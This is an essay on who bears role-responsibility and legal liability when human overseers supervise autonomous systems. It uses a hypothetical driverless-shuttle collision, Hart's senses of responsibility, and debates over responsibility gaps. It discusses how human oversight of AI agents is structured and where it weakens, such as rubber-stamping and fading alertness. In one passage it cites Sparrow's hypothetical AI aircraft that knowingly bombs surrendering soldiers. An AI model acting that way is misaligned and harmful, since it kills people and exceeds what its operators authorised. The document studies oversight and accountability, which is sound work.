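# Responsibility and Liability of Human Overseers of Autonomous Systems: The Shipmaster Analogy and Responsibility Gaps

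## Supervising a machine that acts on its own: the basic terms

A human overseer is a person assigned to watch a machine that acts largely on its own and to intervene, stop it or report when needed. Overseers work with driverless buses, remotely monitored ships and AI software. The question of which tasks overseers have is easily confused with the question of whether they must pay or face punishment when the machine does harm. Merchant shipping keeps the two largely separate. The shipmaster, the person in overall command of a merchant ship, has the duties of command, while the owner and the owner's insurers usually pay for the damage. The master is therefore a useful comparison when asking whether a supervisor of machines can have serious duties without having to pay for every accident.

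### The shuttle case

In a hypothetical case, a transport company runs six driverless shuttle buses on fixed routes through a town. It bought them from a manufacturer that also supplies the driving software, and it employs a supervisor in a control room. Her written instructions are to watch camera pictures from all six shuttles, answer requests for help from shuttles and calls from passengers, press a stop button if she sees danger, and report every incident. One afternoon a shuttle pulls away from a stop, turns across a cycle lane and hits a cyclist, who breaks a leg. The software had registered the cyclist too late and sent no alert. The cyclist was visible on one of the supervisor's screens for about four seconds before the collision, while the supervisor was talking to a passenger who had fallen ill on another shuttle.

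The arrangement is realistic. The Finnish city of Tampere set 24 June 2026 as the start date for running twelve-passenger buses without a safety driver on an ordinary public line. Tamminen (2026) writes in *Driverless robot bus* that staff at a remote monitoring centre follow the buses in real time, can intervene, and have a sound and video link to the vehicle. Elsewhere, the business plan includes having one remote operator oversee several vehicles at once. Olav Madland, who heads the company behind the fleet software, says in Sustainable Bus' *Norwegian authority approves driverless Karsan e-Atak operation without safety driver* that this is possible and that he expects significant cost savings from it.

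What was the supervisor supposed to do? Did she do it? And who pays the cyclist, or faces punishment?

The supervisor's duties were set before any shuttle left the depot, by her instructions, her contract and the applicable traffic rules. The tasks and duties that come with a position are called role-responsibility, one of several senses of "responsibility" that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished. Whether she fulfilled them depends on the facts of that afternoon, when she had two duties to perform in the same four seconds and was busy with one of them. Liability means being legally bound to pay compensation or open to punishment, and her conduct alone does not determine who is liable. The cyclist may have a good claim against somebody even if she did everything right, and if she was careless, the company may still end up paying. Sometimes blame seems called for but no person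 meets the conditions for it, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

### What makes a machine semi-autonomous

In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) call a system autonomous if it makes decisions independently of human control, and they treat autonomy as a matter of degree. At the top of their scale, people hand over both the decision and the resulting action. At the bottom are advisory systems, such as software that recommends a treatment for sepsis but leaves the clinician to give it. "Semi-autonomous" is a loose term for the wide range in between, where the machine works on its own for a time but its designers have reserved some moments or decisions for a person.

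A machine's autonomy is separate from how capable it is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) is about AI agents, meaning software that takes actions in a computer environment. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. On this definition, a very capable agent that must consult its user before every step has less autonomy than a program that can only do sums but runs all day with nobody watching. The definition is useful here mainly because the word "designed" implies that somebody chose how much to leave to the machine. In the shuttle case, the supervisor did not make that choice and had no say in how many vehicles she would watch.

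### Approving, monitoring and setting limits

Engineers and regulators usually classify human involvement by whether the person is "in", "on" or "over" a loop. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, think this image obscures more than it explains, and replace it with a causal test of whether the system would produce its output if the person did nothing. If it would not, the person is in the loop. If it would, but the person can prevent or change the result, the person is on the loop. The test separates a computer that acts only after a human approves from one that acts unless a human objects within ten seconds, although the two designs look similar on a scale of automation.

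The shuttle supervisor is a switch. If she does nothing, the shuttles keep driving, so any complaint about her watching will be that she failed to act. Baum and Laux add that a monitor who watches attentively and rightly leaves the machine alone does not affect what it does at that moment, but she does change what would have happened if it had gone wrong. Much of an overseer's good work is of this kind, so it leaves no visible trace.

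One person can be a gate for one function and a switch for another. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs the human's confirmation before it changes lanes, reroutes around traffic unless the human overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to correct. The human can influence the braking only by adjusting the settings beforehand, such as the distance at which the brakes engage.

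That last kind of control is the most distant of the three. The person decides when, where and within what limits the system runs, then leaves it to run. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes such a person as "over the loop", someone who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) uses a related term from the European Union's 2019 guidelines, "human-in-command", for the person who keeps ultimate authority even while the system runs on its own. In the shuttle company, this would be the manager who decides that the buses stay in the depot when it snows.

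Sources define these terms differently. *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a summary by the law firm Kramer Levin, quotes the 2019 guidelines as defining human-in-the-loop by the "capability for human intervention in every decision cycle". Someone who could intervene in every decision but need not do so would be in the loop under that wording but on the loop for Baum and Laux. A contract that promises "a human in the loop" may therefore guarantee little human involvement.

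According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, approving every decision gives the strongest control but is the slowest arrangement, and reviewers start to rubber-stamp decisions as the volume grows. Monitoring is faster but depends on people staying alert, which becomes harder over time. Control from above scales well but catches harm to individuals late. Approving every action of an AI agent on a long task is not feasible, though developers can require approval for the important steps. Feng and colleagues describe an "approver", whom the agent contacts only when it gets stuck, needs a password or wants a consequential action signed off, and an "observer", who can only read the activity log and use an emergency off-switch. They acknowledge that an agent may have difficulty identifying which actions are consequential.

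*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides an overseer's work into monitoring, deciding and intervening. A radiologist, for example, notices that a diagnostic system has produced a wrong result, decides to override it, and changes the report. The shuttle supervisor could fail at any stage. She might not see the cyclist, might see him but misjudge the danger, or might reach for the button too late. We would need to know which of these happened to give a fair account of the accident.

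Baum and Laux call a person a human overseer only if she has been systematically prepared for the job and is really in a position to monitor and substantially reduce the risk. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy watchdog, similarly warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that merely including a human is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes, and that nobody should use the human to deflect accountability for the system's decisions. A simpler definition, a person assigned to watch and intervene, also includes an overseer whose employer gave her the title and very little else. Whether the law may blame such an overseer is one of the harder questions in this field.

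### Levels of driving automation

For road vehicles there is a standard vocabulary. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from an association of engineers, runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, a vehicle that can drive itself wherever a human could. Three levels matter most for questions of liability:

- **Level 2: the driver must watch.** The system steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver keeps an eye on the road and supervises it throughout. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, puts it this way: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving."
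- **Level 3: the driver may look away but must take over.** The system does all the driving under certain conditions, for instance in motorway traffic jams. The person has to respond when it issues a request to intervene, or when something on the vehicle evidently breaks. SAE International compares this readiness to noticing a fire alarm, which nobody has to stare at in order to hear.
- **Level 4: no driver is needed.** Within set limits, such as a mapped district, the system drives and also brings the vehicle to a safe stop when something fails. Anyone on board is a passenger.

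These levels describe the role that the design gives a person, whatever the person does. SAE International points out that a driver who neglects the road while using a driver-assistance feature still has the role of driver. This is close to what role-responsibility means. The association also calls its levels technical rather than legal, so a judge cannot decide who should pay just from knowing that a vehicle is at Level 3.

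The shuttles are Level 4 vehicles, and their supervisor does not fit the standard's categories well. A "remote driver" steers or brakes from a distance, which she does not do. A "remote assistant" helps when the vehicle meets a situation it cannot manage. In one of the standard's examples, a vehicle stops for an object in its lane, and the assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. The supervisor does this too, but she also watches without being prompted and can stop a bus. The definition of Level 4 does not require such watching, since there is no expectation that a user will need to step in. Her duty to watch must therefore come from elsewhere, such as her employer's instructions, the operating permit or a statute. Germany has had such a statute in force since July 2021. It does not require a driver but, as the law firm Luther summarises it,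 requires a natural person as "technical supervisor" who can intervene in an emergency. Industry has also begun to define the job. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026) offers guidance on training, qualifying and assessing remote assistants.

### Paying and being punished

The cyclist sues for compensation to cover treatment and lost wages, while the state prosecutes, and a conviction may bring a fine or prison. Burton and colleagues, describing English law as it stood in 2019, stress that criminal law requires a much higher standard of fault than a claim for compensation does, so a person can carelessly cause a death and owe damages without having committed a crime. Details differ between countries, but the following distinctions are common to many legal systems.

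**Fault liability** requires proof of carelessness or intent. The usual form is negligence, a failure to take the care reasonably expected of someone in that position. The cyclist has a strong case against the supervisor if she was watching a film on her phone, but a much weaker one if she was on a call with a sick passenger. The company can be at fault in its own right, for instance if it trained her poorly or gave her more buses than anyone could watch.

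**Strict liability** does not depend on fault. In a 2026 paper on automated driving, the research service of the German parliament (the Bundestag) contrasts the strict liability of a vehicle's keeper with the fault liability of its driver. The keeper is, roughly, whoever runs the vehicle at their own expense. On a German street, the keeper would be the shuttle company, and the cyclist could claim compensation from it without showing that anyone had been careless.

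**Vicarious liability** is one party's liability for a wrong that another committed, typically an employer's for an employee. If the supervisor negligently let the collision happen while doing her job, the company owes the cyclist compensation even if it picked, trained and equipped her well. In English law, she is also liable. The employer's liability is strict, but it arises only if somebody committed a wrong. Burton and colleagues point out that a machine cannot commit one because it is not a legal person, so if only the software went wrong, the company is not vicariously liable.

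**Product liability** is the manufacturer's liability for harm from a defective product. Under the British Consumer Protection Act 1987, the injured person need not prove negligence, only that the product was less safe than people generally are entitled to expect and that the defect caused the damage. The cyclist might argue that a shuttle which recognises cyclists too late is defective. But Burton and colleagues argued in 2019 that the Act probably did not cover software supplied without a physical medium, and that a manufacturer could defend itself by showing that the defect arose after the product left its hands. This defence is a serious difficulty for the claimant if the software goes on learning.

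**Liability insurance** is a contract under which an insurer pays the claims that others bring against the insured. It usually changes who pays the victim but not who is liable. In the shuttle case, the company's motor insurer would probably pay. An important limit for overseers is that insurance cannot take the place of a prison sentence.

**Regulatory sanctions** come from the authority that licenses or supervises an activity, and include fines, conditions and the loss of a permit. They are separate from private claims. Official approval does not by itself protect a company from being sued, although Burton and colleagues note that it is hard to call a product defective if it meets the regulator's safety standards. After the collision, the transport authority might suspend the shuttles until the manufacturer had corrected the software, but this would not compensate the cyclist.

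## Being responsible for a task and being liable for a harm

After the shuttle collision, the company's manager, an accident investigator and the cyclist's lawyer could each say that the supervisor was "responsible" and mean something different. The manager might mean that watching the screens was the supervisor's job, the investigator might mean that her failure to press the button was one cause of the crash, and the lawyer might mean that she should pay. In a 1967 essay, which he reprinted a year later in *Punishment and Responsibility*, Hart distinguished four main senses of the word: role, causal, liability and capacity.

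### Hart's drunken sea captain

Hart introduces the senses through a very short story about a ship's captain who drank every night of his last voyage, lost the ship with all aboard and somehow survived. "Responsible", or a relative of the word, turns up in every sentence. Boxer (2014), in *Hart's Senses of 'Responsibility'*, a chapter of Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility*, labels each use with its sense:

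| In the story | Sense | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| As captain, he was responsible for the safety of passengers and crew | Role | Keeping them safe was his job |
| He got drunk and was responsible for the loss of the ship | Causal | His drinking helped to sink it |
| Doctors thought him responsible for his actions, despite rumours of insanity | Capacity | He could understand and control what he did |
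| He behaved irresponsibly and was not a responsible person | Related to role | He did not take his duties seriously |
| He insisted that winter storms were responsible | Causal | The weather sank the ship |
| A criminal court found him responsible for his negligence | Legal liability | The state could punish him |
| A civil court held him responsible for the lost lives and property | Legal liability | He had to pay compensation |
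| He is morally responsible for the deaths | Moral liability | He deserves blame |

Every use of "responsible" in the story, except the one about the storms, concerns the same man. He had the duty, broke it, helped to cause the wreck, was sane, and had to face both the criminal and the civil court. The story is therefore good for teaching the different senses of the word but a poor guide to how often they apply to the same person.

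A storm can be responsible only in the causal sense. Hart also noticed that the tense of the verb is a clue to which sense is meant. Someone who says that a living person *was* responsible for an accident is reporting a cause, while someone who says that she *is* responsible means that she is liable or to blame.

For Hart, role-responsibility comes with "a distinctive place or office in a social organization" and consists of duties to look after other people or to further the organisation's purposes. He used "role" loosely enough to include two friends on a mountaineering trip who agree that one will see to the food and the other to the maps. A soldier whose officer tells him to pick up a piece of litter has a duty, but nobody would call it one of his responsibilities. Hart's best guess was that responsibilities differ from other duties in being fairly complex and needing care and attention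 over a long period. The shuttle supervisor's watch fits this description well.

These duties come with the position, whatever the abilities of the person who holds it. Cane, in *Role Responsibility* (2016), argues that role-responsibility in public institutions rests on authority and power rather than on physical and mental capacity. The same reasoning applies to the control room. The supervisor acquired her duties by taking the job, whether or not anyone could fulfil them with six buses to watch.

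Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, explains that a person has what Hart calls liability-responsibility if she meets a certain range of the conditions for liability, mainly psychological ones, assuming that all the others hold. Legal liability requires all the conditions to be met, so a person can accept responsibility for an accident before anyone knows whether she will have to pay or face punishment.

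### Who is responsible for what

Hart's four senses of responsibility may not all be of the same kind. People are often liable because of their role, and often not liable because they lack mental capacity. One could therefore treat role and capacity as grounds for deciding about liability, which would leave two real kinds of responsibility, causing something and having to bear the consequences. This view suits a court deciding a claim, but it accounts less well for a supervisor, who has all her responsibilities even when nothing has gone wrong and there is nothing for anyone to be liable for.

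Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, keep role-responsibility as a separate sense of responsibility. They build their scheme around the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" and test it on a hypothetical collision between a crewless ship and a crewed one. The actor can be a person, an institution or an AI system, and the occurrence can be an act or omission by the system, a human decision, act or omission, or a consequence such as an injury. "Who is responsible for the shuttle accident?" then becomes a separate question about each occurrence: the manager deciding that one person would watch six buses, the software sending no alert, the supervisor not pressing the button, and the cyclist breaking a leg. Different people may be responsible for different occurrences, and in different senses.

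Porter and colleagues' scheme differs from Hart's. They leave out capacity-responsibility because they assume that the people involved have normal capacities. They also treat moral responsibility as a separate sense and divide it into attributability and accountability. An event is morally attributable to someone who caused it voluntarily and could have foreseen it, so others can reasonably ask for her reasons. She is morally accountable, meaning she deserves blame, only if she also fell short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care.

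For causal responsibility, Porter and colleagues use a test from legal theory. Something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the result. The shuttle's turn, the cyclist's position and the unpressed button were together sufficient for the collision. If the shuttle would have stopped in time had the supervisor pressed the button, her inaction was one of the causes. If the shuttle needed more than four seconds to stop, her inaction made no difference. The test does not rank causes, so the manager's decision about staffing can be a cause alongside the supervisor's inaction. Porter and colleagues mention that NHS England tells patient safety investigators to avoid the word "cause" because of its association with blame and liability. They think the worry is overstated if investigators remember that causing a harm is never enough for liability.

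Porter and colleagues divide role-responsibility into tasks, moral duties and legal duties. An AI system can have only tasks. Detecting cyclists may be a task for both the software and its supervisor, but only the supervisor can have a duty to do it, because the software is neither a legal person nor a moral agent. Some argue instead that people attribute agency and liability to one another and already attribute them to companies, so they could do the same for computer programs if the results were good. Porter and colleagues reply that a program, unlike a company's members, cannot choose to act otherwise. Holding a shuttle liable would also be difficult in practice, because it could compensate an injured cyclist only if somebody had first given it money.

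Porter and colleagues' most useful addition, for anyone who has to write a supervisor's job description, is a set of four criteria for a fair role-responsibility:

- It should be clear, because people find vague duties hard to perform.
- It should be appropriate to the context. Effort on safety, for example, should go to the most harmful risks.
- It should be achievable with the person's abilities and the support available. Expecting someone to take over a self-driving vehicle instantly is unrealistic.
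- It should not conflict with the person's other duties. An engineer should not have to meet a delivery date at the price of making the product unsafe.

The shuttle supervisor's instructions fall short here. Each of the four is clear on its own, but together they don't establish which takes priority when a passenger falls ill just as a bus pulls away from a stop. Six sets of camera pictures may be more than anyone can follow, and a call from a sick passenger is likely to take her eyes off the screens. The manager could have found these problems before the shuttles went into service.

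These criteria are for judging whether someone should have assigned the duty, and an unfair duty can still be a legal one. They matter again after an accident, because a person whose task was too demanding may have been unable to act otherwise, and then she lacks the control that Porter and colleagues require for moral responsibility. A court applying negligence law would instead ask what a reasonable person doing the same job would have done, and a reasonable supervisor might well have answered the call.

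### Why neither implies the other

The claim that role-responsibility and liability are independent has two halves, which need separate arguments.

The supervisor has her duties from the start of her shift, but she can be liable for a harm only if one occurs, and liability usually requires a good deal more. In the common law of negligence, which Porter and colleagues set out, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm was of a kind the duty covered. For most serious crimes, the prosecution must prove both the prohibited conduct and a mental element such as intention or recklessness. The supervisor still has her duties when any of these elements is missing. There may be no accident, or there may be one although she did everything her instructions required. She may have been asleep, but the bus could not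 have stopped in time anyway. Even if her carelessness caused the injury, a statute may direct the claim to somebody else.

The last case depends on what legislators choose to enact, but one coherent legal system that separates duty from liability is enough to show that duty does not imply liability. Logic does not settle whether legislators would be wise to separate them.

The step from liability to duty is harder to judge, partly because Porter and colleagues appear to endorse it. Their summary of how the senses of responsibility relate makes a legal duty a necessary condition of liability. This is correct for negligence, where a defendant who owed no duty of care wins the case. But if it means that the person who pays must be the person who broke the duty, it is wrong for vicarious liability, because a blameless shuttle company still owes compensation for its supervisor's carelessness.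 Porter and colleagues describe vicarious liability in their text but leave it out of the conditions in their summary. Gardner's general explanation of why vicarious liability is possible is that people can become responsible for the wrongs of others by agreeing to it, or by taking up a position that carries this responsibility, such as employer, parent or government minister.

A weaker claim, that nobody is liable unless somebody has broken a duty, would fit vicarious liability, because the supervisor broke a duty. It would not fit the strict liability of a vehicle's keeper in Germany, which requires no mistake by anyone. Gardner gives an even simpler counterexample. If a storm damages his house, his insurer must pay for the repairs even though nobody has broken a duty.

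Gardner accepts that the insurer has a duty to pay, and adds that Hart would call it a role-responsibility. The independence claim therefore needs careful wording, since anyone who is liable to pay compensation has a duty to pay it. The useful claim is that a person can be liable for a harm without ever having had the task of preventing it, as an insurer is when it has to pay for a damaged roof.

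### The four combinations

With the claim in this form, each combination of duty and liability corresponds to a familiar legal position:

| | Liable for the harm | Not liable for the harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Had the task of preventing it** | A driver who carelessly runs over a pedestrian | An American judge whose wrong decision injures someone |
| **Did not have that task** | An insurer that covers storm damage, or an employer that pays for an employee's carelessness | A passer-by who sees a stranger in danger and, under English law, may walk on |

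A judge has a legal duty to apply the law correctly, and people can suffer badly when a judge fails to do so. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the US Supreme Court considered an Indiana judge who had approved a mother's petition to have her fifteen-year-old daughter sterilised, without holding a hearing. The daughter learned of the sterilisation years later and sued. The Court held that the judge was immune from her claim for damages because approving the petition was a judicial act. This immunity did not remove Indiana judges' duty to follow the law.

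The shuttle company, as employer, belongs in the lower row of the table only for the task of watching the screens, which it gave to the supervisor. It also has duties of its own. The passer-by may have a moral duty to shout a warning, but the table covers only legal duties. Some countries impose a legal duty to help, though English law generally does not.

Now suppose that the supervisor did her task. She was watching the right screen, saw the shuttle start to turn and pressed the button at once, but the shuttle hit the cyclist before it could stop. She fulfilled her role-responsibility, so in both England and Germany a negligence claim against her fails because she breached no duty. That does not settle whether the cyclist is compensated. In English law the company is not vicariously liable either, and without a special statute the cyclist would have to show that the company itself was at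 fault or that the shuttle was defective. In Germany he could claim from the company as the shuttle's keeper without showing either.

In the other version, the supervisor neglected her task by watching a film, and pressing the button would have prevented the collision. English law would make both her and the company liable. If the same thing happened in a country whose statute lets injured people sue only the operator of a driverless bus, she would not be liable to the cyclist. She would still have breached the same duty, though, and her employer could dismiss her for it in either country.

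The original case, with the sick passenger on the line, falls between these two versions. Whether she neglected her task depends on which of two conflicting duties took priority, and her instructions did not specify this. In court, the manager who wrote them might have as much to explain as she would.

### Is a duty without a sanction still a duty?

An old objection is that a supervisor's "duty" to watch seems to be only a request if nobody can hold the supervisor liable for failing to do it.

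Jeremy Bentham held that nobody can be under a legal obligation without the threat of punishment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* (2003) explains that, for John Austin, to have a legal duty is to be subject to a sovereign's command that carries some risk, however small, of suffering an evil for disobedience. On either view, a law that removed every sanction for careless watching would also remove the duty to watch.

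Hart attacked the theory in *The Concept of Law* (1961), in the chapter *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*. If a gunman threatens to shoot someone unless he hands over his money, the victim is *obliged* to hand it over to avoid something worse, but it would be wrong to say that he *has an obligation* to. A threat is therefore not enough to create a duty. A duty can also exist without any prospect of punishment. A man who has fled abroad or bribed the police may still have a duty to report for military service, although he stands no chance of being punished. If "he has a duty" meant "he will probably suffer if he disobeys", it would be a contradiction to say that he has a duty but will escape punishment, and it is not.

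Hart's more fundamental objection is that breaking a rule is a *reason* for punishment, so treating the duty as a forecast of punishment leaves out what would justify the punishment. Sanctions normally reinforce duties that already exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a country's highest courts have a duty to apply the law even though they face no sanction for failing to, and that murdering and going to prison is not as acceptable in law as not murdering.

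Hart conceded that there would be little or no point in talking about a particular person's obligations unless officials generally imposed sanctions on offenders. He compared this with saying "he is out" in cricket, which presupposes, but does not assert, that the players, umpire and scorer will take the usual steps. An individual supervisor who cannot be sued can therefore have a duty in a legal system whose officials take breaches seriously. But if no supervisor who stopped watching ever faced consequences, Hart's account would give us some reason to doubt that the duty amounted to much.

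Some legal theorists think that even this gives Austin too little credit. *Was Austin Right after All?* argues that the difference between being obliged and having an obligation supports a sanction-free notion of duty less well than most people suppose, and that the success of Hart's argument against Austin depends on a contested view of what a theory of law is for. The question about overseers can be answered without settling this dispute. Austin required only some risk of some evil imposed for disobedience, and compensation for an injured cyclist is only one possible consequence of a lapse. A supervisor who cannot be sued but can be fined for leaving her post has a legal duty on both Austin's theory and Hart's. Whether the fine is large enough to keep her at the screens is a separate question about incentives.

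### Penalties for the breach and liability for the harm

The objection therefore conflates two things that can happen to an overseer. She can be penalized for breaching her duty, whether or not anyone was hurt, and she can be liable for an injury that resulted from the breach. If the supervisor watches films every afternoon for a month and no shuttle hits anything, she has nobody to compensate, but she can still be punished for neglecting her duty if a rule provides a penalty.

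According to Dockwalk's *Who is liable in maritime accidents*, a captain in Britain can face criminal charges even if no one is killed or injured, because captains in most Commonwealth countries are personally responsible for complying with all kinds of safety regulations. The boating magazine Soundings distinguishes court rulings in liability cases from administrative decisions to suspend or revoke a master's licence. A captain can lose the licence, and with it the job, even if the owner pays every claim.

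A single failure can lead to both kinds of consequence. After the fatal fire on the American dive boat *Conception*, prosecutors relied on three safety violations: no night watch, too little crew training, and too few fire drills. Sailing without a night watch is a breach even on nights when there is no fire. The charge was seaman's manslaughter, which requires a death but only slight fault. Two attorneys quoted in Dockwalk say that for more than 150 years American courts have treated any degree of negligence as enough for a conviction.

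Porter and colleagues define liability as always requiring an actual harm, which hides the difference between being responsible for a task and being liable for a harm. They do this for simplicity and acknowledge leaving out strict regulatory offences, many of which require only a breach of the rules. For human overseers, these offences are too important to leave out, because they let a legislator free a supervisor from paying for accidents while still holding her to account for the part of the job she controls.

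### Full immunity and protection with a limit

Lawmakers can protect an overseer from claims fully or partly. The judge in *Stump v. Sparkman* had full immunity. American courts apply this immunity even when a claimant alleges malice, on the theory that judges who fear lawsuits will not decide freely. The immunity covers only judicial acts, so a judge who drives carelessly to work is liable like anybody else.

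Under Article 34 of the German constitution, when an official breaches a duty owed to a member of the public, liability rests in principle with the state or other public body that employs the official. The injured person claims from that body, which can recover the money from the official only if the official acted intentionally or with gross negligence, meaning roughly a serious and obvious failure to take care. An official who breaches a duty through ordinary carelessness therefore does not have to pay.

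Suppose a statute gave the shuttle supervisor one of these two kinds of protection, and the company paid the cyclist either way. Under full immunity, she would pay nothing, whether she had been helping a sick passenger, watching a film or letting the bus drive on out of spite. Under a rule like Article 34, she would almost certainly be protected if she had been helping the passenger, but not if she had acted out of spite. Watching a film would be open to dispute. A court might find gross negligence if she did so on a busy afternoon, but hesitate if the company had known for months that supervisors watched films and had done nothing about it.

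Immunity from claims for compensation does not usually protect a person from prosecution. An American judge who takes a bribe to decide a case can be immune from the losing party's claim for damages and still go to prison. Likewise, if a statute made the shuttle company pay for every collision, a prosecutor could still charge the supervisor unless the statute also ruled that out.

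## The responsibility gap and the proposals for closing it

In the shuttle accident, we could criticise the supervisor for looking away from the screen or the manager for giving her six buses to watch. Suppose instead that the company has tested the software for years, gives each supervisor a single bus, and has a better safety record than human drivers. A shuttle mistakes a cyclist carrying a large mirror for empty road and hits him before the supervisor, who is watching closely, can stop it. Many people would feel that somebody ought to answer for this, yet everyone involved has a good excuse. Philosophers disagree about whether such cases exist and, if they do, whether they matter once the cyclist has been compensated.

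### Matthias on learning machines, Sparrow on weapons

The philosopher Andreas Matthias brought the term "responsibility gap" into the debate about machines in 2004. *Find the Gap* (Vallor and Vierkant, 2024) explains that he meant machines that work with little supervision and also learn, adapting to their surroundings in ways nobody fully specified in advance. A mechanical loom works unsupervised but does not learn, so if it injures someone under normal conditions, somebody is to blame for failing to foresee or prevent the danger. A learning machine can surprise its makers even under normal conditions, and people may accept this unpredictability because the machine performs better overall.

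Matthias's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she could have foreseen it and had some control over whether it happened.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine often can neither foresee nor control what it does in a particular case.
3. When such behaviour causes harm, it is therefore unfair to blame them.
4. The machine does not deserve blame either, because it is not a moral agent.
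5. In some of these cases, blaming nobody offends our sense of justice.

Most moral philosophers agree that responsibility requires control and foresight, though they disagree about the details. Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, points out that ignorance doesn't excuse a person who *should* have known, and much of the dispute about machines is over what people should have known. He finds it plausible that makers and operators lack the required control and foresight. In machine learning the computer does much of the programming, so people lose control well before anyone uses the system. People on the spot could shut it down, but they would probably notice the danger too late.

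In Robert Sparrow's 2007 version, an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms and want to surrender. Sparrow stipulates that the machine did this knowingly, not because of a targeting error or confusion about its orders. A human pilot would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should stand trial when there is no human pilot. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, summarises why Sparrow rules out each candidate. The programmers could not fully control or predict what the machine would do. The commanding officer's orders did not determine its choice. The machine acted for reasons of its own, but it cannot suffer, so punishing it would be pointless.

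Matthias's and Sparrow's arguments are often cited together, but they assume different kinds of machine. Matthias's argument requires a machine whose behavior its makers cannot predict, and many such machines exist. Sparrow's requires one that makes its own decisions in a much stronger sense. A shuttle that mistakes a mirror for empty road has not decided to hit anyone, so Matthias's argument is more relevant to overseers. Both arguments are about who deserves blame or punishment, and neither shows that victims will go without compensation.

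### Several gaps under one name

In 2021 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divided the responsibility gap into four, which they and their co-authors summarise in Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*. Burton and colleagues have a different list of three: a responsibility gap, which is close to the culpability gap of the other list, a liability gap, and a "semantic gap" between what designers intend a system to do and what they manage to specify. Together these make six:

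| Gap | What is missing | Example from the shuttles |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody who deserves blame | Everyone took proper care, but the cyclist has a broken leg |
| Moral accountability | Somebody who understands the system and can explain its behaviour to others | Nobody at the company can tell the cyclist why the bus turned |
| Public accountability | A public official who can explain the system to those entitled to ask | The transport authority cannot tell the town council how the software it approved works |
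| Active responsibility | People who are able to meet their obligations | One supervisor cannot watch six buses |
| Semantic | A complete specification of what the system should do | The designers meant "stop for cyclists" but did not think of mirrors |
| Liability | A party that has to compensate the victim | The cyclist pays for his own treatment |

Burton and colleagues trace their three gaps to the same causes: an unpredictable environment, an unpredictable system, and the transfer of decisions from people to the system. They illustrate the unpredictability with a recognition program that gives an 83% probability that part of a video frame shows a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human, the probability drops to 26% and the program rates a road sign as more likely. A specification to "brake for pedestrians" does not settle what the vehicle should do when the classification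 changes from one frame to the next. Engineers can narrow the semantic gap by restricting where and when a vehicle runs, but this makes the vehicle less useful.

An active responsibility gap, unlike a culpability gap, exists before anything goes wrong, as soon as a supervisor has more buses than she can monitor. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that fixing one gap will not fix the rest. More explainable software, for example, would not make anyone pay compensation, and people would understand the software no better under a new liability rule.

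A lack of information can also look like a responsibility gap. Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, give the example of someone who steps in chewing gum. Whoever dropped it is to blame, although the victim will never find out who it was. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people, several people were to blame, but so many had contributed that it is hard to say how much blame each deserves. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had not fitted warning lights. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. The original shuttle accident, in which a manager had overstretched the supervisor, looks more like the ferry case than a true gap.

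### The case against a gap

Nyholm thinks the debate wrongly assumes that machines act on their own. He grants that a self-driving car has a kind of agency, since it pursues goals, responds to its surroundings and follows traffic rules. But people choose its destination, set its rules, watch how it performs, and can stop or alter it. He therefore calls the driving a collaboration in which the humans are in charge, and compares it with an adult and a child robbing a bank together. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but nobody thinks this creates a responsibility gap, because the adult planned the robbery, supervises it and would step in if necessary.

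Nyholm argues that a machine's unpredictability does not create a responsibility gap. Someone who knowingly uses a dangerous device that works by a randomising algorithm is responsible for what it does precisely because she knew that she could not predict it. For Nyholm, the difficult question is which human is most responsible, and he suggests asking who supervises the machine, who can start or stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it, and who understands roughly how it works. Ownership and roles also matter. After one of Google's test cars hit a bus in February 2016, the company accepted some responsibility. After a fatal crash in a Tesla on "autopilot" that May, Tesla said that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Nyholm finds both responses reasonable in principle, because Google's engineers monitored and updated their car, while Tesla's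 driver was supposed to supervise his.

Three of Nyholm's questions point to the shuttle supervisor, who watches the bus, can stop it, and sees it better than anyone else at the company. The other two point to the manufacturer and the manager. If we count the supervisor's stop button as control without asking how many seconds she had to use it, we avoid a gap by holding responsible the person least able to prevent the accident. Nyholm does not recommend this, but his questions allow it. He also accepts that real gaps could appear if people lost control of their machines altogether, and leaves such cases to another theory.

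Lauwaert and Oimann dispute the premise that blame requires control. They imagine a driver who knows he has epilepsy, sets out anyway, has a seizure and injures a cyclist. He had no control over the car at that moment, but he is responsible because he knew the risk and chose to take it. A commander who sends out an autonomous weapon, or an owner who sets off in a self-driving car, is in the same position, because they know what kinds of accident can happen even though they cannot know which one will. On this argument, the most obvious person to hold responsible for the shuttle is the manager who decided to run it, rather than the supervisor.

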